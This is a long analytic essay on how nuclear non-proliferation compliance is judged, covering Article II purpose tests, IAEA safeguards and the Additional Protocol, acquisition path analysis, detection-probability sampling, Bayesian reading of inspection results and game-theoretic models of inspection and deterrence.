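Sokolski replies that the treaty's meaning has changed before. Article V promised non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, for uses such as digging canals. The clean-up costs exceeded the benefits, no state applied, and governments came to regard any nuclear explosion as illegitimate. The comparison gives him only limited support, because states gave up peaceful explosions that nobody wanted, whereas Australia, Canada, South Africa, Argentina and others declined to give up fuel making when President George W. Bush asked them to in 2004.

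Wohlstetter's argument also does not fit well with the purpose test, although the two often appear together. If inspectors cannot warn in time about separated plutonium, it matters little whether the country holding it is trusted today. Wohlstetter therefore wanted to keep readily usable material out of the hands of every state without nuclear weapons. Ford instead defended Bush's proposal to limit transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology to compliant states that already had full-scale working plants. Neither timing nor purpose is the only test under that proposal, because a state without such a plant would have to buy its fuel from others even if its plans were entirely peaceful.

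### Inferring purpose without playing politics

Inspectors can weigh uranium, but people can only infer a government's purpose, and those who do may have interests of their own. In *The Problem with Nuclear Mind Reading*, Acton (2009) objects that the IAEA's investigators do not and cannot assess intentions. He argues that stressing intent leads governments into unresolvable arguments about ambiguous activities, and that they then become less likely to act decisively and the treaty loses credibility.

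There is some reason to worry that politics affects judgments of purpose. Wohlstetter reports that South Korea complained in the 1970s that the United States treated it differently from Japan over reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel. The United States had not objected when France sold such a plant to Japan, but it opposed a French sale to South Korea. He attributed this to a muddled policy that had changed between the two sales, and did not claim that anyone had compared the two countries' intentions. It would have been hard for South Korea to tell whether the cause was a muddled policy or a judgment about its intentions. Officials within a government can also disagree about what their intelligence supports. Arms Control Today (2005) reported a public dispute over whether the evidence supported claims by John Bolton, a senior State Department official, about biological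 weapons work in Cuba. That case concerned another treaty and proves nothing about the nuclear indicators, but it involved the same kind of inference.

Defenders of the purpose test can answer that courts routinely infer purpose from conduct, and that other governments can check for front companies and false export papers. They can add that Article II would do little good without such inferences. If enrichment could not count against a state until the state made a part with no conceivable use except in a weapon, the treaty would apply only near the end of the weapon's development, as Myrdal worried in 1965.

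Acton's objection is more convincing as advice about enforcement than as an interpretation of the treaty. Governments can believe that purpose matters under Article II and still prefer to act on a breach that is easier to prove. They did so with Iran, and Kerr thinks the lack of a Security Council ruling on the treaty itself made little practical difference. Purpose still played some part in that case, since in 2005 the Board also cited the "absence of confidence" that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful as a reason the matter fell within the Security Council's competence.

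Another way to limit political judgements is to demand strong evidence of purpose. In a note to his chapter in Sokolski's collection, the American lawyer Eldon Greenberg quotes Australia's representative at the United Nations in May 1968, who held that states could not be denied nuclear materials and equipment until it was "clearly established" that they would go into weapons. Under that standard, purpose still decides, but suspicion is not enough. It would easily protect country A, but it might also protect country B for many years while B's stock of uranium grew.

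### Capability, intention and the reach of Article II

A country that could build a bomb may not want one. Wohlstetter himself supplied much of the evidence for this. After 1945 scientists repeatedly forecast that bombs would spread about as fast as countries learned to make them. Harold Urey, a chemist who worked on the American bomb project, expected half a dozen more nuclear powers in as few as five years. In 1960 the writer C. P. Snow said that a dozen or more states could have the bomb in perhaps six years. But only three more countries tested a nuclear explosive in the 22 years after Britain's first test. Wohlstetter concluded that "political will is the key", and credited alliances and security guarantees with weakening the demand for weapons.

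The same history gives some support to the view that an uneconomic nuclear programme need not be aimed at weapons. Wohlstetter described countries that acquired research reactors for prestige without having anyone trained to use them. In the United States, General Electric spent $64 million on a reprocessing plant in Illinois that never opened. An uneconomic programme is therefore weak evidence of a weapons plan unless it also makes military sense, and the State Department was right to include both conditions in its indicator.

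But a government's intentions can change faster than its factories. Wohlstetter answered the optimists that civil programmes were bringing countries closer to a bomb, so that a smaller political shock would be enough to make them build one. This is also a problem for the purpose test. Suppose a government enriches uranium for peaceful purposes for ten years and then, after a war scare, decides it wants a bomb. On the purpose view, its stockpile becomes part of a violation as soon as it decides, although nothing in the plant has changed. Outsiders judging by purpose would get no earlier warning than the inspectors.

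Lawyers may also doubt that the decision alone would breach the treaty. Kerr notes that the State Department relied heavily on the idea that a state's apparent intentions can show a violation of Article II, but that not all experts share this interpretation. He cites a personal communication from Persbo, who otherwise defended the IAEA's inquiries into Iran. The negotiators chose to leave out the Soviet wording about preparation, which counts against reading the article so broadly.

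Foster's wording suggests a middle position. He said that facts about the purpose of an activity "would tend to show" non-compliance, which makes purpose evidence about what the state is doing rather than an offence in itself. On that reading, a government that merely hopes for a bomb has not violated the treaty, while one that enriches uranium for a bomb it has decided to build probably has. Ford went further in 2005, saying that Article II required states to refrain from activities designed to develop a nuclear weapons capability. A state might want that capability as insurance without ever deciding to build a weapon. Foster spoke of acquiring an explosive device, so his statement gives little support for calling that state a violator, and the treaty's text gives even less.

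The purpose test also depends on safeguards more than its supporters tend to admit. Deliberate safeguards violations and undeclared facilities are two of the five indicators, and inspectors often establish the violations. An exile group made Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz public in 2002, but much of the related work that Iran had failed to report came to light only through IAEA inspections and Iran's later disclosures. However, Iran at the time had to send design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived at a plant, so building one in secret could be evidence of purpose without yet breaching that rule.

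Without those two indicators, a government can point only to odd procurement, heavy security and poor economics, all of which have ordinary explanations. The test is therefore weakest for a fully inspected programme in a state with no known breach, which is the case that best illustrates the theory. To make a convincing charge against such a state under Article II, a government would need more direct evidence, such as the bomb components in Foster's examples. The IAEA could seldom supply that evidence because its mandate over weapons work is limited.

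## The view that wide enough inspection can establish compliance

A government that has decided to build a nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, and mining, enriching or separating it leaves traces. Supporters of wider inspection therefore want inspectors to look for material and equipment rather than try to work out intentions. They accept that a clean result at declared plants cannot support a finding about a whole country, but they hold that inspectors can reach such a finding if they also have enough information and access to search for undeclared work and find none. The IAEA has worked on this basis since the 1990s.

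For the 20 years before that, inspectors evaluated each plant separately. At a declared research reactor, they checked whether the operator was secretly making plutonium but did not look for a second reactor elsewhere in the country. According to an analysis from Harvard University's Belfer Center, the agency believed any secret programme would have links to the declared one, and that inspectors would discover it through those links. The Iraqi programme that came to light in 1991 had no obvious links to the country's declared programme.

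At the end of 1993 the IAEA began a reform programme at the Board's request. Part of it used powers that the agency believed it already had, though Joyner disputes this. Analysts would assess everything they knew about a state together instead of plant by plant, and fit the inspections to that state. The agency later called this the state-level concept. The rest needed new powers, set out in the Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997.

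### What the Additional Protocol adds

The model Additional Protocol extends a state's reports to activities that come before nuclear material or support its use. The state reports its fuel-cycle research, the location and capacity of its uranium mines, and factories that make certain equipment, such as centrifuge rotor tubes. It also reports exports of specified equipment and its general plans for the next ten years, and describes every building on a nuclear site.

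Analysts can check these reports against one another. Suppose a mine can produce 300 tonnes of uranium a year, but the state's other reports account for only 200. The mine may have run below capacity, or 100 tonnes may have gone to an undeclared plant. The protocol entitles the IAEA to ask how much the mine produced that year.

Inspectors also gain what the protocol calls complementary access. They must usually give 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already inspecting the same site. They can visit mines and declared sites without suspicion, but only selectively, because under the protocol the agency may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". They can enter a research laboratory or a centrifuge factory elsewhere only if the visit could help to resolve a question or an inconsistency. The state may restrict what they see to protect commercial secrets or information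 useful to weapon makers, as long as they can still answer their question.

Environmental sampling works because handling uranium leaves invisible particles on walls and equipment, and a laboratory can measure how enriched a single particle is. If a plant has declared only low-enriched uranium and a swipe from its wall contains a highly enriched particle, the operator has to explain where it came from. The explanation may be innocent, such as contamination on second-hand equipment. The IAEA and its partner laboratories are developing ways to date uranium particles, which would help to test such explanations.

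### Mapping the routes to weapons material

Inspectors cannot search a whole country, so the IAEA has to decide where to look. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the current method, acquisition path analysis. An acquisition path is a series of steps by which a state could obtain enough material for a bomb. The state might divert declared material, misuse a declared plant, build a secret one, or combine these.

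A group of IAEA staff with different kinds of expertise maps the paths open to each state and estimates how long each would take. To make the estimates consistent, the agency defined a model secret plant with help from experts from the European Commission and 13 countries, including Russia and the United States. They set standard times for processing one bomb's worth of material and specified the industry, equipment and knowledge a state would need to build and run the plant. The IAEA group then classes each path as near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) or long term (five years or more).

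The group next sets a goal for how well inspection should cover each path. The goals are higher for short paths and for those that involve enrichment, reprocessing or material that a state could readily use in a weapon. To meet them, the group sets targets for detecting individual steps, then chooses the measures and how often to use them. Several levels of management and a committee review the plan before the Deputy Director General for Safeguards approves it.

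A country with a uranium mine and two imported power reactors, but no enrichment or reprocessing plant, could remove used fuel from a reactor and separate the plutonium in a secret plant. Cameras and seals at the fuel pond would guard against the first step, and satellite images, trade records and environmental samples might reveal the plant. The country could instead mine undeclared ore, turn it into gas and enrich it in a hidden centrifuge hall. Checking every kilogram at the two reactors would not reveal this second path, because it involves no declared material. Inspectors would depend on mine reports, records of equipment purchases and analysts at headquarters. They would not have to detect every step, since finding the ore shipments or the centrifuge parts could expose the whole path.

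The analysis depends on how well the group knows the country. If the state had secretly bought a working centrifuge design abroad, the group might estimate that the state was five years from having enough uranium for a bomb when it was only two years away, and so plan too light a search. The IAEA therefore reassesses each state's capabilities in enrichment, reactors and reprocessing from time to time, but it cannot account for capabilities it has no way of learning about.

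### How analysts follow up inconsistencies

Analysts compare the state's declarations with inspection results, satellite images, trade data, published research and anything other governments send them. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA made nearly 3,000 visits, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. That averages about 15 images and five samples for each of the 191 states involved. The IAEA does not spread them evenly, but the figures show that much of the evidence about undeclared work has to come from analysis rather than visits. The Belfer Center put the yearly safeguards budget at a little over 3 per cent of the New York City Police Department's.

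If the IAEA finds an inconsistency, the protocol normally gives the state a chance to explain it before the agency asks for access. If the explanation does not resolve the matter, inspectors can visit and take samples, and the results may raise new questions. Inspectors used complementary access in this way in Iran, which was applying the protocol provisionally at the time, and found man-made uranium particles at places Iran had not declared. The agency then spent years asking Iran to explain them. In 2025 the IAEA still had not found where the uranium was, and its Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that the agency could not give assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful until Iran helped to resolve the outstanding issues.

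When no such questions remain and the evaluation is complete, the secretariat can draw the broader conclusion, which the Director General reports to the Board in the annual Safeguards Implementation Report. IAEA staff can therefore give a state the agency's most favourable finding on their own judgement, but a finding of non-compliance requires a decision by the governments on the Board.

### The wording of the two conclusions

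To draw the weaker conclusion, the IAEA must find no indication that a state diverted declared material. To draw the stronger one, it must also have completed its evaluation of the state as a whole and found no indication of undeclared material or activities. The published wording of the two conclusions differs by one word, with "declared" material in the weaker and "all" material in the stronger. The Egyptian news site El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, a summary of the newest Safeguards Statement, gives the following numbers for states with comprehensive agreements in 2025.

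| Situation of the state | IAEA conclusion for 2025 | States |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol in force, evaluation complete | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
| Additional Protocol in force, evaluation continuing | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 63 |
| No Additional Protocol in force | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 32 |
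| Early exemption for states with little nuclear material | No conclusion | 11 |

Iran, which the IAEA dealt with separately, brings the total to 182. The first row has 75 states, the same number as in 2024. The 63 states in the second row have accepted the protocol, but the IAEA either has not finished looking for undeclared work there or has not yet been able to rule it out to its own standard. That does not make them suspects. The IAEA uses the same wording for the 32 states without a protocol, but because it thinks it lacks the information and access to say more about them.

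The IAEA's phrase "no indication" means that its staff looked for signs of undeclared material in the ways available to them, and that nothing they found still points to any. It does not mean that they looked everywhere or would certainly have noticed a secret plant. The conclusion that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" is a stronger claim, because it describes the country rather than the search.

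Governments sometimes claim more than the IAEA does. The United Arab Emirates received the broader conclusion for the fourth year running in 2025. In Gulf News' *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, the head of the country's nuclear regulator said the finding reflected a commitment to keeping "all nuclear and related activities" exclusively peaceful. The IAEA's sentence mentions nuclear material but not related activities. The newspaper's own summary was more careful than either statement, reporting that declared material remained in peaceful use and that there was no indication of undeclared material or activities.

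### The objections of Russia and other states

When Russia began to challenge the state-level concept in 2012, other governments shared some of its concerns. They asked what counted as relevant information about a state, and whether the IAEA secretariat could apply the concept without approval from the Board or the General Conference. Some thought officials were planning each country's inspections "behind closed doors". Russia also worried that the IAEA had no reliable way to detect forged information.

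In Arms Control Today, Rockwood called the challenge surprising because Russia had supported the early reforms and, as a nuclear-weapon state, has no comprehensive agreement of its own. These facts may cast doubt on Russia's motives, but they do not rebut its objections. In August 2013 the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, sent the Board an 11-page explanation and promised another document the following year. The Board took note of the explanation, which in IAEA practice does not mean approval.

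The Belfer Center replies to the charge of subjectivity that information guides inspections but does not replace them, so a finding of non-compliance must still rest on ordinary verification or on the state's failure to cooperate with it. If a tip about a particular building is wrong, the state can let inspectors in and prove it. This is a good answer to a government that fears a false accusation about a building, but it helps less when the accusation rests on a document that describes experiments and gives no address. Iran said for years that hostile states had fabricated such material. The IAEA answered that it had received its information from several states and checked it against what it had learned independently from inspections and purchasing records.

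The reply also does little to address favourable findings, which depend on judgement more than accusations do. An inspector who finds undeclared uranium has a sample to show, but an analyst who concludes that a country has none must weigh many small pieces of information and decide that together they don't indicate any. The Belfer Center acknowledges that this work is more qualitative than traditional safeguards, in which probability calculations determine how often inspectors visit and what they check.

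Critics who call the IAEA's state-level concept unequal have to say what equal treatment would be. Under the older approach, two countries with the same type of reactor received the same inspections, even if only one had the skills and equipment to separate plutonium. The IAEA now sets its goals for each state according to the state's technical capabilities, the safeguards agreement it has accepted and the conclusion the agency has drawn about it. The agency says this lets it treat states differently without discriminating. None of these criteria depends on whether a government is friendly with the United States or Russia, so the agency's reply is fairly convincing for the planning of inspections.

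The International Atomic Energy Agency can apply the same standard to every tip and still receive far more tips about some states than others, because a country with powerful rivals is more likely to have its secrets passed to the agency than one whose allies run the best intelligence services. Ignoring intelligence would not be a sensible remedy, since the Belfer Center observes that intelligence had helped to expose every case of non-compliance up to the time of its writing.

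The critics were right that the method needed tightening. In 2019 the IAEA started a project to make its path analysis more consistent across states. It finished the new procedure in 2024, twelve years after Russia first objected, and by mid-2025 had applied it to 45 states, all of which already had the broader conclusion. The agency reports that the results are consistent and reproducible, and that the expected number of yearly visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of these states. It is still adapting the method for states without the broader conclusion, where a charge of unequal treatment would matter more.

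### A finding for one year

The broader conclusion covers a single calendar year, and the IAEA publishes it after that year ends, so a government reading the latest statement in late 2026 is reading about 2025. Critics can fairly say that a finding which needs renewing every year cannot establish that a state is a reliable member of the treaty. Defenders of the annual conclusion can reply that permanent approval would be far worse, because a state could change its plans the day after receiving it. Annual renewal also means that inspections continue.

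Once the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion, it can inspect the less sensitive parts of a state's programme less often. Rockwood gives the example of a power reactor that uses low-enriched uranium. If the agency is satisfied that the country has no secret reprocessing plant, it can cut inspections of the reactor from four a year to one, because spent fuel is of little use to a bomb maker who cannot extract the plutonium. This reasoning is sound as long as the finding is correct. If the agency has missed a reprocessing plant, it will make fewer inspections of the fuel that supplies the plant. The agency might still correct the error in its yearly evaluation of the whole state, but it would have less evidence from the reactor.

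Renewal does not help much with separated plutonium either. The Belfer Center points out that a state could remove it from safeguards in the time it takes to move a container out of storage. Wohlstetter's worry about warning time therefore applies whether a state has the stronger or the weaker conclusion. The Center recommends limiting the activities themselves, such as by separating only as much plutonium as reactors will use immediately and matching enrichment capacity to demonstrated fuel needs.

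### Weapons work without nuclear material

A state can design a warhead, test its explosives and buy its electronics without using any uranium or plutonium. Russia, like Joyner, has questioned whether the IAEA has the authority to investigate such work. The Belfer Center responds, much as Persbo did, that the work may be a sign of hidden material. Even those who would let the IAEA investigate only work connected to nuclear material have not agreed on how close the connection must be.

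The practical limit is harder to overcome than the legal one. Explosives tests and computer models have uses besides weapons work, and may leave nothing for inspectors to find. The Belfer Center thinks the IAEA will usually be unable to give credible assurance that a state is doing no weapons work, though in most countries an evaluation should show no reason to suspect any. It adds that in Iran and Iraq, purchases, publications and intelligence together suggested weapons work that no single source could have shown. So the search for undeclared material can sometimes reveal a weapons programme, but when the IAEA draws the broader conclusion, it does not certify that there is no such programme.

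### Whether the broader conclusion establishes compliance

IAEA member states declared in the resolution *Strengthening the effectiveness and improving the efficiency of Agency safeguards* (2024) that safeguards promote confidence by "providing assurance that States are complying" with their safeguards agreements. They did not mention the rest of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Country B in the earlier example could in principle receive the broader conclusion while stockpiling declared uranium for a later bomb, provided the agency found no sign of undeclared work.

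The stronger sentence goes beyond what inspectors have observed, even as a finding about nuclear material. The Belfer Center calls it an inference and suggests that the IAEA might do better to report only that it found no indication of undeclared material. That wording would be more accurate, though governments would probably draw the same inference. People also establish many facts by inference. A clean search is good evidence against a secret programme only if such a programme would probably have left signs that the searchers could find.

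Experience has not tested this view very well. Soon after the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, the Belfer Center noted that no case of non-compliance had involved a state with an Additional Protocol. The protocol may have deterred cheating. But a government that plans to cheat also has good reason not to accept it, so the record would look much the same if inspectors were only moderately good at finding secret plants.

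The broader conclusion is best understood as a well-supported expert opinion, and the support varies among the 75 states that received it. One state may have no uranium industry and few engineers who could build one. It would need years of foreign purchases and construction to make enough material for a bomb, and analysts would have many chances to notice. Another may already make centrifuges and employ thousands of people who understand them, so it could equip a small hidden plant from its own factories. The IAEA searches harder in the second state but words its conclusion about both the same way.

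Other governments cannot easily tell how strong the evidence is in each case, because the IAEA keeps what it learns under safeguards agreements confidential. The Belfer Center proposes that a small group of trusted experts review how the agency reached particular decisions, and that states voluntarily publish parts of their declarations. Reviewers could check whether analysts had followed the method and treated similar countries alike. They would also need to know how often the method would miss a hidden plant to judge how strongly a clean result supports a finding of compliance.

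## The view that inspection sets the odds of detection

Verification theorists start from the detection probability, the chance that an inspection regime would notice a given violation if it took place. In their view, inspection determines how likely inspectors are to notice each kind of violation, and how soon. It therefore does more than reduce suspicion, though it cannot prove that a state complies. Other governments can use those odds to decide how far a clean result should reassure them, and a state considering cheating can use them to decide whether to risk it.

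A hypothetical state keeps 100 kg of plutonium in a declared store, in 100 sealed containers of 1 kg each. It could empty eight containers and refill them with something that looks and weighs the same. That would give it 8 kg, the IAEA's planning figure for one bomb. Or it could make plutonium at a secret site. Inspectors would have a good chance of noticing the removal but a poor chance of noticing the secret site.

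### Adequate and effective verification

No verification regime would detect every violation, so governments have to decide which ones it must be able to detect. Krass (1985), in *Verification*, a book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, examined how the United States and the Soviet Union had argued about this. In the book's *Conclusion*, he drew on almost 40 years of arms control to argue that verification is adequate if it can detect militarily significant violations in time for an appropriate response. He thought a rule that treated every possible violation as equally important would worsen political tensions and then fail because of them.

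American officials in the 1980s preferred the word "effective". Krass linked it to a military doctrine that valued even a marginal lead over the Soviet Union, which made small violations matter more. But Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, gave the Senate a definition of effective verification in 1988 that was close to what Krass called adequate. Nitze wanted to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond effectively and so deny the other side the benefit. The Arms Control Association, an American group that supports such treaties, similarly said in 2010 that verification serves to increase confidence that each side is keeping to the limits and to give enough time to respond if one is not.

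People who accept this wording can still disagree about which violations are significant. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, a critique from the mid-1980s, noted that Americans had debated the meaning of adequate inspection and serious violation for 25 years. It also said that the strategic arms agreements of the 1970s limited missile launchers rather than warheads, partly because satellites could in theory detect launchers, while counting warheads required inspections that Moscow refused.

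In the plutonium example, the answer depends on who owns the store. Eight kilograms could give a state its first bomb and change the military balance in its region. Russia and the United States already have thousands of warheads, so losing the same amount from one of their stores would matter much less militarily.

### From a standard to a number of containers

The model safeguards agreement calls for timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but gives no figures. As Rosenthal and colleagues explain, the IAEA defined a significant quantity as the approximate amount from which one could not exclude the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. Only the nuclear-weapon states knew from experience how much that was, so the agency relied on a 1967 United Nations report. It also chose, as a matter of policy, to plan around a state's first weapon.

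The figures are open to challenge. The American critics Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine argued in 1995 that a technically capable state would need only 1 to 3 kg of plutonium for one device, and the US Department of Energy has said that 4 kg is hypothetically enough. The IAEA's timeliness goals are to notice a loss within one month to one year. They rest on processing times that Rosenthal and colleagues call very rough, and the same figure applies to states with very different skills. The goals also affect costs because they determine how often inspectors must visit.

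The IAEA has even less basis for choosing a detection probability. The purpose is to deter diversion through the risk of discovery, but nobody outside a government knows how much risk it would accept. That could depend on how well the government expects to hide the diversion, what punishment it foresees and its domestic politics. The IAEA therefore sets targets for the one variable it controls, the probability of detection, ranging from 20 to 90 per cent depending on the material.

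A target probability determines how many containers inspectors must measure. If they choose *n* of *N* containers at random, each emptied one escapes with a probability of about 1 − *n*/*N*. If the state has emptied *d* of them, all *d* escape with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Inspectors decide what chance of a miss they will accept, call it β, and solve for *n*:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

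For the store, *N* is 100 and *d* is 8. A 90 per cent chance of detection means a β of 0.1, which gives a sample of 25 containers. Other detection targets give very different sample sizes.

| Chance of finding at least one emptied container | Containers to measure |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 25 |
| 99% | 44 |

Inspectors would have to measure 93 containers to be certain of detection, because the first 92 could all be untouched. Raising the chance of detection from 90 per cent to certainty would nearly quadruple the work. This is why verification theorists think a demand for proof is unreasonable even at a declared site.

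The choice of significant quantity matters about as much. If 4 kg is enough for a bomb, the state needs to empty only four containers, and inspectors must measure 44 to keep a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four. If they still measure 25, their chance falls to 69 per cent.

The formula holds only if the state cannot predict which containers inspectors will choose and the instruments always reveal a substitution. A thief could take 80 g from every container instead of emptying eight. Each would then be only 8 per cent short, and a quick test that distinguishes plutonium from lead would not detect the loss. Inspectors therefore need some precise measurements as well as many quick ones. Rosenthal and colleagues add that a state knows much of the inspection plan in advance, which is one reason the agreement allows some visits without notice. They also report that nobody has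 been able to assign a detection probability to some measures, such as camera surveillance.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the two sides discussed visits to the sites of suspicious tremors. These visits would also give foreigners a chance to spy. Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three a year and Washington was asking for seven. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach people who want to limit AI, Daley (2026) observes that both numbers were political judgements about how much remaining uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

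The sampling formula can show how much the number of visits mattered. Suppose there are 100 unexplained tremors in a year, and eight are secret tests. Three random visits would reach at least one test site about 22 per cent of the time, and seven visits about 45 per cent. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, or worse if they reached a test site and found no proof. Experts could have improved these estimates with better data, but they could not have told either government whether roughly doubling the chance was worth letting in more foreign inspectors.

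Both sides used technical uncertainty to support their case. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but how much it mattered in practice depended on the local geology and on whether the state could dig the cavity unnoticed. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley describes how opponents of a ban relied on the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed how difficult this method would be. The two governments also disagreed on procedures and treaty language, and the talks on a full ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the tests that most needed inspection.

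Some demands for inspection were not meant to be accepted. In *The politics of verification*, a chapter of his book, Krass recounts that President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that Nixon must have known Moscow would almost certainly refuse. Soviet negotiators wanted to agree on the goal before discussing controls. Ambassador Tsarapkin compared the American approach to quarrelling over mothballs for a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. Krass gives an American reply, that it makes sense to find out whether anything will preserve the skin before shooting the bear.

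Verification rules in treaties generally reflect a similar mixture of technical and political reasons. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, using features such as how deeply inspectors could look and whether visits were automatic. They decided themselves how much each feature counted, and the score measures how intensive the rules are rather than how often inspectors would catch a cheat. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk weapons, but there were large exceptions, which Wan and colleagues thought the politics of the negotiations explained better than the danger of the weapons.

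### What a clean result is worth

Suppose another government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the state with the plutonium store is cheating. That figure is its prior, the probability it gives to a violation before it sees the inspection result. Suppose also that inspectors never raise a false alarm. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance of a violation after a clean result:

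chance after = p(1 − D) / [p(1 − D) + (1 − p)]

Here *p* is the prior and *D* is the detection probability. For example, in a hypothetical group of 1,000 states like this one, 100 are cheating.

If violators could only steal from declared stores, inspectors would catch 90 of the 100. The other 10 would be among 910 states with clean results, so the chance that a state with a clean result was cheating would be 1.1 per cent. If violators used only secret sites, where *D* is 0.1, inspectors would catch 10 and miss 90, and the chance would be 90 in 990, or 9.1 per cent. Inspectors would report the same clean result in both cases, but in the second it would hardly reduce suspicion.

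The other answers to Foster's question correspond to different values of *D*. The closer *D* is to 1, the more nearly a clean result establishes compliance. If *D* is 0, as it was for country B's declared stockpile, the result changes nothing. *D* would also be 0 for a secret site if, as Joyner argued, inspectors could look only at declared material, so the dispute over the IAEA's mandate is partly about the value of *D*.

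Repeated clean inspections can lower the probability of cheating. If inspectors have an independent 10 per cent chance each year of finding a secret site, ten clean years reduce the probability of cheating from 10 per cent to about 3.7 per cent. But the chances are independent only if inspectors might succeed next year where they failed this year. If the site is under a mountain, beyond the reach of their methods, later clean years add no evidence to the first.

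### What an alarm is worth

Real inspectors raise false alarms because instruments drift, clerks make mistakes, and a particle on a wall may have arrived on second-hand equipment. Suppose that inspection raises an alarm over 5 per cent of honest states, and that one violator in five would steal from the store while the other four would use a secret site. If the chance of detection is 0.9 at the store and 0.1 at a secret site, the overall detection probability is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.26.

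Among the 1,000 states, 26 of the 100 violators and 45 of the 900 honest states would set off an alarm. Only 26 of the 71 alarms would be real. An alarm therefore nearly quadruples the probability that a state is a violator, from 10 to about 37 per cent, but a government that treated the alarm as proof would be wrong almost two times in three.

If a second, independent inspection with the same odds also raised an alarm, the chance of a violation would rise to 75 per cent. The inspections have to be independent because a faulty instrument used in both will give the same wrong reading twice. The value of a second check supports the IAEA's practice of asking for an explanation and taking new samples before it reports a violation.

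Inspectors could instead make the first check more sensitive. If that raised the detection rate from 26 to 50 per cent and the false alarm rate from 5 to 15 per cent, they would catch almost twice as many violators, but the share of alarms that were real would fall to 27 per cent. Krass described the political side of this trade-off, in which verification has to both deter cheating and build confidence that the parties are complying. A system designed to miss nothing produces many ambiguities and suspicions, which damage confidence, but one designed mainly to reassure can make its users complacent and tempt states to stretch the limits.

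### When detection deters

A state that is deciding whether to cheat cares about the odds for a different reason. Suppose it would gain *G* if it cheated unnoticed and lose *L* if inspectors caught it. On average it does worse by cheating when *D* × *L* is greater than (1 − *D*) × *G*, which means that detection deters it when:

D > G / (G + L)

If the loss would be four times the gain, the threshold is 0.2. The probability of detection is 0.9 for stealing from the declared store, so the state would lose 3.5 times *G* on average. The probability is only 0.1 for a secret site, so the state would gain half of *G* on average. Inspection therefore deters theft from the store but not the use of a secret site. To deter the latter without improving the search, other governments would have to threaten a loss more than nine times the gain.

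The regime does not deter cheating in general, even though the overall detection probability of 0.26 is above the threshold, because the state chooses the route. A government that had done this calculation would never use the store, so it is wrong to assume that one violator in five would. If every violator used a secret site, the overall detection probability would fall to 0.1, and only about 18 per cent of alarms would be real. An average over several routes is therefore a poor measure of an inspection regime, and it makes sense for the IAEA to set separate goals for each acquisition path.

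The threshold also suggests that inspectors may be measuring more containers at the store than deterrence requires. Measuring three gives them a 22 per cent chance of catching a theft, just enough to deter this state. They could skip 22 other containers and use the time to look for secret sites. But other governments would then learn less from a clean result at the store, which would reduce a 10 per cent suspicion of theft only to about 8 per cent. They could be more confident than that only if they trusted the estimates of *G* and *L*, which depend on a foreign leader's private judgement. A leader who expects an invasion may value a bomb so highly that no realistic chance of detection would deter him.

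On the invented figures for tremors and tests, Khrushchev's three visits in the 1963 argument would have been just enough to deter a government that stood to lose four times what it might gain. If the loss only equalled the gain, deterrence would require a 50 per cent chance of detection, and even Washington's seven visits would have been too few.

### Inspectors and violators as opponents

States also watch inspectors and adapt to them. Game theorists, who study decisions that depend on what an opponent will do, took up this problem in the early 1960s. In a 1962 paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, the mathematician Melvin Dresher analysed the case in which inspectors can make fewer visits than there are periods in which a state could cheat.

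The smallest version has two years and one visit. The state may cheat once, and it sees whether inspectors come in the first year. It gains one unit if it cheats unnoticed and loses one if inspectors catch it. If inspectors always came in the same year, the state would cheat in the other. Their best plan is to come in the first year with a probability of one third. Cheating at once then succeeds two times in three, for an average gain of a third of a unit. If the state waits, one time in three it can cheat without inspection in the second year. Otherwise it faces a certain inspection and behaves, so its average gain is again a third. Inspectors benefit from an unused visit because the state has to take it into account.

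Dresher assumed that whatever one side won, the other lost. That does not fit arms control very well, since inspectors would usually prefer a state that never cheats to one they catch cheating. In 1966 the Israeli mathematician Michael Maschler dropped the assumption and found that inspectors can gain by announcing their strategy in advance.

In the store example, suppose each check costs money and inspectors don't announce how often they will check. If the state never cheated, inspectors would be tempted to stop checking, and then the state would have a reason to cheat. The only stable outcome is that inspectors check some of the time and the state sometimes cheats. Now suppose inspectors publicly commit to measuring three containers a year, chosen at random, without revealing which ones. They do about as much work as before, but the state now knows that its chance of being caught is 22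 per cent, which is above its threshold, so its best reply is to comply every time.

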